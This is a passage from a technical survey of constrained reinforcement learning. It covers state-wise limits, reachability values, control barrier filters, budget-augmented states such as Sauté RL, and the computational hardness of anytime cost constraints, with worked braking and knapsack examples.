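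McCarthy and colleagues provide a clearer case, because their task has a known safe solution. Their agent can reach a goal by a short path, which usually has a low cost but occasionally a very high one, or by a longer path with a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost on the short path was rare enough, WCSAC took neither path and never reached the goal. They attribute this to cautious exploration, since an agent that overestimates the cost of the long path won't try it often enough to correct the estimate. Their own algorithm, which explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, found the safe path. However, OQ-SAC adapts that algorithm and still failed in navigation, so better exploration alone may not be enough.

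In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) blame inaccurate critics for the poor results of Lagrangian methods at low cost limits. Their agent learns a model of its environment and can use it to compare possible sequences of actions before acting. It discards sequences whose predicted cost is too high and chooses among the rest by reward. If too few are safe, it looks for the lowest predicted cost instead. They report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks and better results than competing methods.

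They measured mean cost, but with a budget of 25, any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less must be tail-safe by Tetteh and Fleming's definition. The optimiser is the most likely cause of the failures on PointGoal1, where some agents gave up nearly all the reward and still had high costs in the tail. On PointButton1 and the other navigation tasks, the task itself may still be partly responsible.

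## Limits on every state and how they are enforced

Even a strict limit on the tail leaves room for a few bad steps. When a single one is too many, as it may be for a car in traffic, the designer can forbid unsafe states outright. The state-wise constrained problem is

maximise J(π) subject to h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t of every run

where h is zero or negative in safe states. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, add two conditions that matter for real machines. The rule must hold from every starting state in a given set, and the agent can use only actions within the limits of its motors or brakes. The limits on its actions cause much of the difficulty, because a car with unlimited brakes could ignore an obstacle until the last moment.

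### Safe now, but unable to stop

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) studies a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state is its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v, its action is how hard it brakes, and the rule is d ≥ 0.

Suppose the car travels at v = 20 metres per second and can slow down by at most b = 8 metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) = 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 24 metres away, the car has not broken any rule yet, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 4 metres per second.

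The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy never breaks the rule. A policy that brakes only half as hard needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so a distance of 30 metres is outside its feasible set, although a policy that brakes harder could still stop in time. The *largest feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy can stay safe. For this car, these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2b). Feasible sets turn the requirement to stay safe forever into a condition on the present state.

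*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to poorly trained policies and to constraints that cover too few future steps, and illustrates both with a braking task. After 50 training steps, the agent still drove into states where it could no longer meet its constraint, but after 10,000 steps it had essentially stopped doing so. A controller that planned only five steps ahead began its hardest braking when a collision was already unavoidable, and a longer planning horizon prevented this.

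### Reachability values

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, finds feasible sets by giving each state a number for the worst violation still to come. For a given policy,

V(s) = the largest value of h(sₜ) on the run that starts from s

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) explains that if V(s) ≤ 0, the policy satisfies the constraint from s onwards. Let V*(s) be the lowest value that any policy can achieve. The largest feasible set consists of the states where V*(s) ≤ 0. For the car, h = −d and the safest policy is full braking, so V* = v²/(2b) − d. At 24 metres and 20 metres per second, V* is 1 because the car needs one metre more than it has in order to stop.

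The worst violation from now on happens either now or later, so if the next state s′ follows with certainty,

V(s) = max(h(s), V(s′))

An agent can learn V from single steps, much as it learns expected reward, except that the update takes a maximum instead of a sum. It can also learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as safely as possible. *Safe Score Matching* defines the feasible actions in a state as those with Q(s, a) ≤ 0. The agent pursues reward in states that have feasible actions and otherwise tries to recover.

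The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* identifies finding the *largest* feasible set as the main challenge. Conventional methods compute V* on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's grid has 10,000 points, and the grid for a drone with ten variables has 10²⁰.

Hao and colleagues avoid the grid by training a neural network to predict risk. They give each state an unsafety score u(s), which is 0 if the state is safe and otherwise rises towards 1 with the size of the violation. The long-term risk F is

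F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) · E[F(s′)]

If the score were 1 for any violation and nothing were random, F would equal γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, and 0 if no violation occurred. F is therefore zero exactly on the policy's feasible set. The agent can learn F from its own runs, without knowing how its actions affect the world, but the learned version is approximate. In the braking task, its boundary closely followed the true stopping distance over most of the range but was less accurate in states the agent had rarely visited.

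The training method updates the policy to raise reward and lower F together. If the two aims conflict, it removes from each update direction the part that works against the other. The trained car stopped in time from all 15 test positions, and its mean cost was 1.05% above the best possible. A car trained with CPO also stopped in time from all 15, but its cost was 39% above the best possible.

Hao and colleagues also compared methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each method five times. In CarGoal, their method's episode violation rate was 0.5%, compared with 47% for CPO and 48% for a Lagrangian method, and it earned more reward than either. In RacecarGoal, its violation rate was 4.5%, compared with 26% for CPO, but it earned less reward. CPO and the Lagrangian method were designed to limit expected total cost rather than the violation rate. An earlier method that also learns feasible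 regions had a violation rate of 84% in RacecarGoal, so learning feasible regions doesn't ensure safety by itself.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside a chosen set of safe states and zero on the edge, so its sign is the opposite of h's. The agent must choose actions that satisfy

B(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) · B(sₜ)

for some η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the agent may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. A margin of 10 can fall to 9 and then to 8.1, but never below zero. Bista uses the standard term *forward invariance* for this property: a run that starts inside the set stays inside it.

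The condition helps only if the agent always has an action that satisfies it. The distance d is a poor barrier function for the car. In the model of Hao and colleagues, the distance the car loses in the next step depends on its current speed, and braking affects only the step after that. A fast car near the obstacle may therefore have no action that satisfies the condition. A better choice is B = d − v²/(2b), the distance left after an emergency stop, because full braking keeps it constant.

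Yun and colleagues note that such a function becomes much harder to construct and verify as the number of state variables grows, and that the result is often too cautious. They instead start from a small set of states near a steady condition, where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. They then train a *backup policy* to reach this set quickly without breaking the rule on the way. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the set within a fixed time. Only the small set needs a proof, because the simulation checks the route to it.

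The idea resembles the return policy of Moldovan and Abbeel, but it assumes that the designer knows exactly how the machine moves. In a test with three state variables and a long time limit, the backup policy could save the machine when starting from 98% of the states in one cross-section of the largest feasible set.

### Correcting an action before it happens

Once a program knows which actions are safe, it can check each action that the policy proposes. If the proposal a₀ is safe, the program lets it through. Otherwise it usually substitutes the nearest safe action:

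choose the safe action a that minimises ‖a − a₀‖²

This is a *projection*, and the program that performs it is a *safety filter* or *safety layer*. If the policy's action would keep the car at the same speed near the obstacle, the filter instead applies the gentlest braking that the barrier condition allows.

Filters differ mainly in how they determine which actions are safe. Zhao and colleagues' survey of state-wise methods covers several approaches. The implicit safe set algorithm tests actions one step ahead in a simulator. SafeLayer, an early method, uses recorded data to fit a linear model of how each action changes the next cost. Recovery RL uses recorded data to train a safety critic that predicts violations and a recovery policy that takes over when the critic predicts danger. Conservative Safety Critics starts without such data and draws new actions from the policy until a critic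 trained alongside the policy accepts one.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Protection during training |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function | Yes, if both are correct |
| Backup policy | Equations of motion and a small set with a proof of safety | Yes, from any state that the backup policy can save |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | An accurate simulator and the machine's limits of movement | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
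| SafeLayer | Recorded data | Only where the linear model is accurate |
| Recovery RL | Recorded data | Partial, because the critic can miss a danger |
| Critic trained alongside the policy | Nothing | No guarantee |

Methods that need less prior knowledge also give weaker guarantees. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao and colleagues state that no method can guarantee state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. For example, an agent that has never braked and has no model of braking can't predict how far it will roll before it stops.

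Yun and colleagues tested their filter on two simulated tasks designed so that the target path leaves the safe set. A vehicle had to follow a winding path without leaving its lane, and a drone had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling lower than the top of the loop. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes per trained policy.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
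|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method (SAC) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The large penalty was almost as safe as the filters, but without any proof of safety, and it followed the path less closely than the filter with the backup policy. The ordinary barrier filter did badly on the drone because its condition could adjust only the thrust. The condition made no use of rotation because rotating the drone changes its height less directly.

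The proof for the backup method covers any policy behind the filter, even an untrained one, provided that the run starts in a state from which the backup policy can keep the system safe. In the same experiments, when Yun and colleagues removed the drone's filter after training, the share of safe episodes fell to zero. When they trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe on its own, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

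A filter based on a poor model may do nothing. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses a learned model of how the machine moves. The filter worked on a cart balancing a pole and on a simple drone. On two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, the model's error was so large that the filter's conditions became trivial to satisfy, so the filter never enforced the speed limit during training.

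A working safety filter can also make a stable controller circle endlessly, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For example, a robot may stop safely in front of an obstacle and never reach its goal. For linear systems, they adjust the controller and the filter together. In their simulations, this removed some of these unwanted resting points while keeping the robot inside the safe set.

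### Tracking the highest cost so far

Policy optimisation can also handle a state constraint without a filter. Zhao and colleagues do this with *state-wise constrained policy optimisation* (SCPO), which limits the highest cost in a run. This is difficult because the highest cost is a maximum over steps rather than a sum of step costs.

Their solution is to keep a record M of the highest cost so far and to charge the agent only when a new cost exceeds it:

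D = max(c − M, 0)

After each step, M, the highest cost so far, rises by the charge D. If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the run. The total always equals the highest cost because each charge raises M exactly to its new level.

The charge depends on both M and the current cost, so the agent's state must include M. The expected highest cost is then an ordinary expected total, which an algorithm like CPO can limit. This turns a constraint on single states into a constraint on a sum over the trajectory.

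At each update, SCPO requires

J_D(πₖ) + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) · ε · √(δ/2) ≤ w

Here J_D(πₖ) is the current policy's expected highest cost, E[A_D] is the predicted change summed over the steps of a run, H is the last time step and w is the limit. The third term accounts for error in the prediction, which CPO's constraint leaves out. ε and δ play the same roles as in CPO. With runs of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.02, the third term is 200ε.

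The guarantee covers only the *expected* highest cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still violate the limit when in use, and recommend adding an explicit safety monitor in critical applications. They set the limit to zero in all their experiments, which in theory rules out violations. However, the implementation only approximates the update, and the measured costs were low but not zero.

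The experiments cover 14 combinations of robot and obstacle, each trained twice. In the hazard tasks, the cost is how far the robot has entered a forbidden zone, and in the pillar tasks it is 1 for every step in which the robot touches a pillar. The table shows the mean total cost per episode for four of the harder combinations.

| Method | Point robot, 8 hazards | Point robot, 8 pillars | Drone, 8 hazards | Walker, 8 hazards |
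|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.54 | 3.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| CPO | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| SafeLayer | 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| SCPO | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SCPO had the lowest cost per step, averaged over training, in all 14 combinations and the lowest cost per episode in 12. Its reward was at most about 7% below the unconstrained agent's in these four tasks. Since every contact with a pillar adds at least 1 to the cost, a mean cost of 0.26 per episode implies that at most 26% of episodes included a contact. With a single pillar the mean was 0.004, so at most one episode in 250 included a contact. Each result comes from only two training runs, so small differences between methods mean little, but most of these gaps are large.

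SafeLayer was sometimes worse than no protection. With a swimming robot and one hazard, its mean cost was 10.0, against 0.5 for the unconstrained agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate when a robot moves in complicated ways.

The running maximum makes learning harder because it stops increasing once a run has reached its highest cost, so the network that predicts future increases is trained mostly on zeros. SCPO discards many of these zeros to balance the data, and in a test with the drone, costs came close to zero only with this step. The running maximum can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because after a robot first touches a pillar, further contacts in the same run add nothing to the maximum.

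*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses both the mean and the variance of the highest cost in a run to bound that cost with high probability. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the mean, which individual runs can exceed, but it still allows rare violations.

### Combining a step limit with a total

Some tasks need both kinds of limit. A robot hand can tolerate some strain on its joints over a whole task, but no single movement should bend a finger dangerously far. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated hands with a limit of 35 on the expected total cost and a limit of 1 on the cost of any step. It turns the step limit into a sum using the same running maximum as SCPO.

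Each update first improves the policy for reward alone, then moves it back towards satisfying the two limits while keeping it close to the result of the first stage. Each limit has its own weight, which the algorithm adjusts much like a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm uses the mean over episodes for the total cost. For the step limit, it takes the highest cost in each episode and uses the value that 95% of episodes stay below, because averaging would let mild episodes offset severe ones. Up to 5% of episodes could still exceed the limit without affecting this measure.

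A strict enough limit on each step's cost makes the limit on the total unnecessary. If no step's cost exceeds D, the discounted total can't exceed D/(1 − γ), so it stays within its limit of 35 whenever D ≤ (1 − γ) × 35. With the discount factor of 0.998, D would have to be 0.07 or less. The step limit of 1 is far above that, so a hand could respect it at every step and still greatly exceed the limit on the total.

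The experiments used five tasks, with three training runs for each method. Zhou and colleagues also gave the competing methods both limits, but some met the limit on the total and still had many costly steps. In two tasks, they also removed one limit at a time. With only the limit on the total, the hand had more unsafe steps, because a brief violation adds little to the total. With only the step limit, the hand had few unsafe steps but learned the task more slowly and less steadily. The policy also worked on a real robot arm and hand, although Zhou and colleagues report no violation rates for that test.

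### Harm from permitted steps

A limit on each step is easy to enforce. A filter needs only the current state and the proposed action, and it can block the action before any harm occurs. If a violation happens, the designer can find the exact step that caused it.

But a limit on each step can't prevent harm that builds up from permitted steps, as the example of the robot with a budget of 1 showed. Tracking the highest cost doesn't solve this. When the robot crosses the wet patch and then takes the shortcut, the charge is 1 for the patch and 0 for the shortcut, so the shortcut's cost doesn't count.

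Zhao and colleagues observed this with a simulated humanoid. SCPO gave it the lowest cost per step of all the methods, but a higher total cost per episode than several of them, because the humanoid took longer, more cautious routes around the hazards. To keep every run within a budget, a filter would need to track the cost the agent had already accumulated.

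## Turning a trajectory constraint into a state constraint by adding memory

A safety filter can enforce a limit on a total by tracking how much of the budget is left and blocking any action that would use more than that. The same idea works for learning algorithms and for many other rules. If the state records the right facts about the past, a condition on the whole trajectory becomes a condition on the current state.

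### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. A *summary* m of the run so far is enough to check the condition, and the agent can update m at each step from its old value and the latest state, action and cost.
2. The pair (s, m), called the *augmented state*, can replace s as the agent's state. It is still Markov, because the next m depends only on the current pair and on what happens in the current step.
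3. A run obeys the condition exactly when it never reaches a forbidden pair.

The rule is then a state constraint in the larger problem, and any method for state constraints can enforce it.

For the robot with a budget of 1, the summary is the unspent budget. The junction splits into two states, one with 1 left and one with 0 left, and the rule forbids the shortcut in the state with 0 left. A Markov policy on these states can take the shortcut only after the dry patch.

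Other rules need other summaries. Each count in the table includes one value for "rule already broken".

| Rule | Summary | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most 25, each cost 0 or 1 | Unspent budget | 27 |
| Never run out of fuel, with a 20-unit tank and whole units | Fuel level | 22 |
| At most three costly steps in any ten, each cost 0 or 1 | The last nine costs | 513 |
| Never do B after A | Whether A has happened | 3 |

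Rules about longer sequences of events need a small state machine, called an automaton, to track progress. In principle, every rule about single runs can be checked from a summary of the history, because the summary can be the entire history. This is useful only when a much shorter summary is enough.

Like the car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, a robot with 1 left in its budget when every route ahead uses 2 hasn't broken the new state constraint yet but can't avoid doing so. McMahan and Zhu list the augmented states by working forwards from the start, using only actions that can't exceed the budget at that step. They note that some of these states may be dead ends, unless the agent always has an action that uses none of the budget. Planning backwards from the end of the run then identifies the dead ends.

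### The remaining budget and Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this argument into a general training method, whose name is short for "safety augmented". They start from an every-run limit on the discounted total cost. Because the running total never falls, this is the same as a limit at every step. The budget left before step t is

wₜ = d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁)

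To update wₜ, the agent would have to know the time, because the next cost counts with weight γᵗ. Dividing by that weight removes the problem. With zₜ = wₜ/γᵗ,

zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ − γᵗcₜ)/γᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, starting from z₀ = d

The variable z expresses the remaining budget in units of current cost. Suppose γ is 0.9, the budget is 10 and the agent incurs a cost of 1. It has 9 left, and 9/0.9 is 10 again, so it can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever. The discounted total of those costs is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which equals the original budget. Without discounting, z falls by the cost incurred at each step, and Sootla and colleagues use this version in their experiments.

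Sootla and colleagues then remove the constraint by changing the reward. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and minus infinity once z is negative. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an expected return of minus infinity. If the best policy has a finite expected return, it stays within the budget with probability one. They prove that such a policy also solves the original every-run problem.

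Training can't use an infinite penalty, so in practice the agent receives a reward of −n at each step after exceeding its budget. Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n, under mild conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the state and z. As n grows, the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty.

A finite n is still a fixed penalty, so the agent can still gain by risking going over budget. If exceeding the budget reduces the return by 200 in total, an action that earns an extra 1 and exceeds the budget once in 1,000 runs still raises the expected return. A very large n can also disrupt training. On a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually high-cost runs, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary signal in that task lies between 0 and 1.

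A wrapper around the environment adds the remaining share of the budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward once the agent exceeds the budget, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to change. Sootla and colleagues applied the wrapper to the standard algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC on a pendulum swing-up task. They trained each version five times and tested each policy on 100 runs. All test runs of the wrapped algorithms stayed within the budget of 30, while some runs of CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it.

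These tests can't establish safety with probability one. A policy that goes over budget in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs without a violation. In the Safety Gym tasks, where the state has 46 or 56 variables, a few runs exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's four versions of budget-as-state all failed to control the tail on PointGoal1.

The budget is the starting value of z, so one policy can work with several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies did about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs with unusually high cost. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 gave better control of cost.

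The method does not prevent violations during training, and each additional budget adds a variable to the state. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method may need less data.

### A flag for past violations

A joint chance constraint limits the probability of *ever* entering an unsafe set U, and here the summary is a single flag. Let b be 0 at the start and switch to 1 when the run first enters U, after which it stays at 1. If the last step is H, then

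P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) = E[b_H]

so the constraint becomes E[b_H] ≤ δ. This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint that charges 1 at the end of a violating run and nothing otherwise. Unlike the union bound, it charges each violating run only once, however long the run stays in U. The flag at most doubles the number of states, so for a finite problem with known transition probabilities, the linear programme can solve it exactly.

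The result is still a constraint on the distribution of runs. The flag records whether the current run has failed, but the limit is on the share of runs that fail, which can't be determined from a single run. Adding memory therefore turns a rule into a state constraint only if the rule must hold in every run.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* needs a second piece of memory because its objective counts only the cost of safe runs. When a delivery robot uses energy, it is still uncertain whether the run will end safely and the energy will count. The paper therefore adds the accumulated energy cost to the state and, in an extra step at the end, counts it only if the run was safe. It proves that, under standard continuity conditions, a Markov policy on this augmented state is optimal.

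The accumulated cost can take any value in a range, so the paper divides that range into a grid of cost levels. Each level needs its own copy of the original states, so 10,000 positions and 100 cost levels give about a million states.

### The policy must see the summary

An algorithm can track the budget internally and still train a policy that doesn't receive it as input. McMahan and Zhu prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad, using essentially the robot's problem. The budget is B, and the first step costs either B or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, one action earns x and costs B, and the other earns and costs nothing. A policy that observes the first cost earns x/2 on average. A policy that doesn't observe it must never take the rewarding action, because the budget might already be spent, so it earns nothing. The gap between the two policies grows without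 limit as x grows.

The same proof works for longer runs in which the policy records every cost except one. It also shows why a designer can't do without memory by setting a lower limit on expected cost. In the robot example, a memoryless policy stays within budget in every run only if the designer lowers that limit from 1 to ½, which rules out the shortcut altogether.

Sootla and colleagues tested this by hiding the remaining budget from the policy while keeping the penalty for exceeding it. On the double pendulum, the agent performed much worse and left a large part of its budget unused. They suggest that it acted cautiously because it couldn't observe how much budget remained. On the simpler pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference. Those test runs all started near the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar in every run, and the policy didn't need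 a separate record of it.

### Limits that depend on the policy

Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to convert limits on totals into limits on single steps. Their Lemma 1 is the basis for this: the total stays within budget exactly when every cost is at most the budget remaining at that step. (The lemma's displayed formula ends the sum one step too early, but the proof uses the full total.)

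Lemma 3 applies this to budgets that must hold on every run. It converts formulation 5 in the earlier table, an almost-sure limit on the total cost, into formulation 7, an almost-sure limit dₜ on the cost of each step, where dₜ is the budget remaining at step t. Similarly, Lemma 2 converts formulation 1, a limit on the expected total cost, into formulation 4, a limit dₜ on the expected cost of each step, where dₜ is now the expected remaining budget under the policy π.

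Under the survey's definition, one formulation converts into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows exactly the same policies. The designer must therefore fix the limits dₜ before choosing a policy, but in Lemma 2 the limits depend on the policy they are supposed to constrain.

Fixed per-step limits cannot replace a limit on the expected total cost. Suppose a task has two steps, each step can cost 0 or 1, and the expected total may be at most 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step, and another only at the second. Both satisfy the constraint, so the limit for each step must be at least 1 to allow them. But these limits also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

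Lemma 2 is therefore true only in the weaker sense that a policy's expected total is within budget exactly when the policy meets the step limits calculated from its own behaviour. This restates the original constraint without simplifying it. Wachi and colleagues use the lemma to rank formulation 4 as at least as general as formulations 1 and 2, but that ranking fails when the limits are fixed.

The same example applies to Lemma 3 if its limits can depend only on time, but there memory solves the problem. The remaining budget is a fact about the current run, so the designer can add it to the state and fix in advance the rule that the agent never spends more than remains. The expected remaining budget in Lemma 2 depends on what the policy would do in other runs, which the agent can't learn by recording its own past.

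### How many totals are there?

With costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25, the summary has 27 values. If costs have two decimal places, it can have 2,502. The number can also grow exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose the agent can incur or avoid a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. Each sequence of choices gives a different total, so after 30 steps there are more than a billion possible totals.

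McMahan and Zhu call the largest number of totals that the agent could face at any one time the *cost diversity*, D. In a problem with S states, A actions, H steps and at most n possible costs for each action, their exact method takes time proportional to

H · S² · A · n · D

and the finished policy needs memory proportional to H · S · D. Everything except D is part of the size of the original problem.

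They show that some such difficulty is unavoidable, because an anytime constraint can express the *knapsack problem*. In that problem, someone has to choose items of the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes one step of a run, and the agent either takes the item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost, or skips it. Here is a small case with a budget of 10:

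| Step | Reward if taken | Cost if taken | Possible totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0, 5, 6, 10 |

The best policy skips the first item and takes the other two, for a reward of 14. The first item has the highest reward, both in total and per unit of cost, but taking it leaves too little budget for either of the others, so the agent earns only 9. This case is trivial because there are only four totals to track. With 50 items and long, irregular costs, there can be about 10¹⁵ combinations, almost all with different totals.

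McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is *NP-complete* even with one state, two actions and no randomness, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. Acting at random can increase the agent's reward under a limit on the mean, but not under an anytime constraint. Any random policy that obeys an anytime constraint can be made deterministic without losing reward, by always choosing the best of the actions that it sometimes takes.

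With two budgets, even finding a policy that obeys both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the *partition problem*, which is to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent must add the next number to one of two totals, and the budget for each total is half the sum of the list. For the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, each budget is 9, and the agent can add 3 and 6 to one total and 4 and 5 to the other. The two totals together must equal the sum of the list, so a policy can obey both budgets only if an equal split exists.

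This also rules out efficient approximation in general, because an algorithm that always returned a roughly optimal policy within both budgets would solve the partition problem. The proof depends on unavoidable costs. If the agent can always choose an action with zero cost, as in the knapsack example, it is easy to find a policy within budget, though that policy may earn no reward.

These hardness results assume only that P and NP differ, which is still unproved.

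The problem is tractable when costs have few digits. If a computer stores each cost with k bits of precision, then for one budget

D ≤ H · 2ᵏ⁺¹

McMahan and Zhu conclude that the exact method takes polynomial time if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. They add that the method is always efficient in this sense on real computers, because their precision is fixed. But 32-bit costs and 1,000 steps still allow up to 8.6 trillion totals. In their experiments, the exact method took about a minute on a random knapsack problem with 15 steps.

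A neural network can take the remaining budget as an extra input, so there is no need to list the totals. However, the network has to learn from examples how behaviour should change with the budget, and the exact method's guarantee no longer applies.

### Approximating the cost or the reward

The simplest way to reduce the number of totals is to round the costs. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ. Rounding understates each cost by less than ℓ, so a run of H steps can exceed the budget by at most Hℓ. If the designer tolerates an excess of ε, the unit can be ε/H. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that never exceeds the budget.

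With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a permitted excess of 1, the method tracks about 10,000 totals. On random knapsack problems with 100 steps, it took 2 seconds when the permitted excess was 10% of the budget and less than a millisecond when it was 100%.

A designer who can't accept any excess can run the same method with a budget of B − ε. The true total then never exceeds B, but the reward may fall sharply, because a small cut in the budget can exclude the best policy. In the knapsack example, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.99 reduces the best reward from 14 to 9. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, the loss of reward was small, even in the worst of ten trials at each run length.

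McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, keeps the budget exact and approximates the reward instead. The method reverses the problem. For each level of reward, it asks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn it:

| Reward | Lowest cost in the knapsack example |
|---|---|
| 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 23 | 16 |

The answer is the highest reward whose cost fits the budget, which is 14. The algorithm rounds rewards to keep the table short. It may therefore return slightly less reward than possible, but it never underestimates a cost.

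When the environment is random, the augmented state contains a *value demand*, the expected reward the agent still has to earn. After each action, the agent divides this demand among the possible next states. The robot with a budget of 1 starts with a demand of ½. It can assign a demand of 0 to the wet patch and 1 to the dry patch, which average to ½. At the junction, the robot takes the shortcut if its demand is 1 and the detour if its demand is 0. The reverse assignment also averages to ½, but its worst run costs 2, so the algorithm rejects it. The robot stays within budget, although its state doesn't record the cost so far.

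McMahan proves that this finds a deterministic policy that respects the budget and earns within ε of the best possible reward, in time proportional to at most

H⁷ · S⁵ · A · r³ / ε³

where r is the largest reward for one step. The proof covers anytime constraints, almost-sure limits on the total, and expected-cost constraints for which the designer insists on a deterministic policy. Whether polynomial-time approximation was possible in the last case had been open for nearly 25 years. In practice, the running time may still be too long. With 100 steps, the factor H⁷ alone is 10¹⁴.

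The method handles only one such constraint at a time, because the partition problem still rules out approximation when there are two budgets. McMahan also excludes chance constraints as provably impossible to approximate. That result can't apply to a limit on the chance of entering a fixed unsafe set, since adding one flag to the state turns that limit into an expected-cost constraint. The difficult case is a limit on the chance that a *total* exceeds a budget, because the flag then depends on a running total that may have exponentially many values.

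### Memory in place of a multiplier

Some tasks never end, and their rules limit a long-run average. For example, an agent controlling a radio transmitter may have to keep its average delay below a target. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adapts Sauté RL to such tasks. Its summary z is the total excess cost so far, which rises when a step's cost is above the permitted average and falls when it is below. The method rounds z to multiples of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

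An infinite penalty would be unsuitable here, because the agent can make up for an early excess later. Yu and colleagues instead give the agent the reward

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the next value of z. The function Φ is zero when there is no excess, curves upwards at first and then becomes a straight line:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

With Λ = 2 and W = 10, one more unit of excess lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 when z is 0, by 1.1 when z is 5, and by 2 when z is 10 or more. The intermediate values of Φ cancel when the rewards are summed over a run, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ at the final excess.

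The slope of Φ acts like a Lagrange multiplier that rises with past violations. An ordinary multiplier changes the reward function during training, so the values the agent is learning keep changing. Here the reward function on the augmented state stays fixed, and the agent only has to learn how the original environment behaves, since the update rule for z is known.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total excess and the reward lost during learning grow roughly as √T. With earlier efficient methods for the same class of problems, they grew as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000. The proof relies on three assumptions: the problem is finite, the agent can move between all the states that matter in the long run, and some policy satisfies the limit with a known margin to spare.

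This guarantee is weaker than an every-run budget, because the total excess may keep growing as long as its average per step shrinks towards zero. The memory is also large, with about four billion possible values of z over a million steps.

### Keeping only the recent past

Sometimes the agent can't see the full state. A robot with a poor camera may have to combine many past images to work out where it is, and the relevant history can grow without limit. A simple remedy is to keep only the last few observations and actions and treat them as the state.

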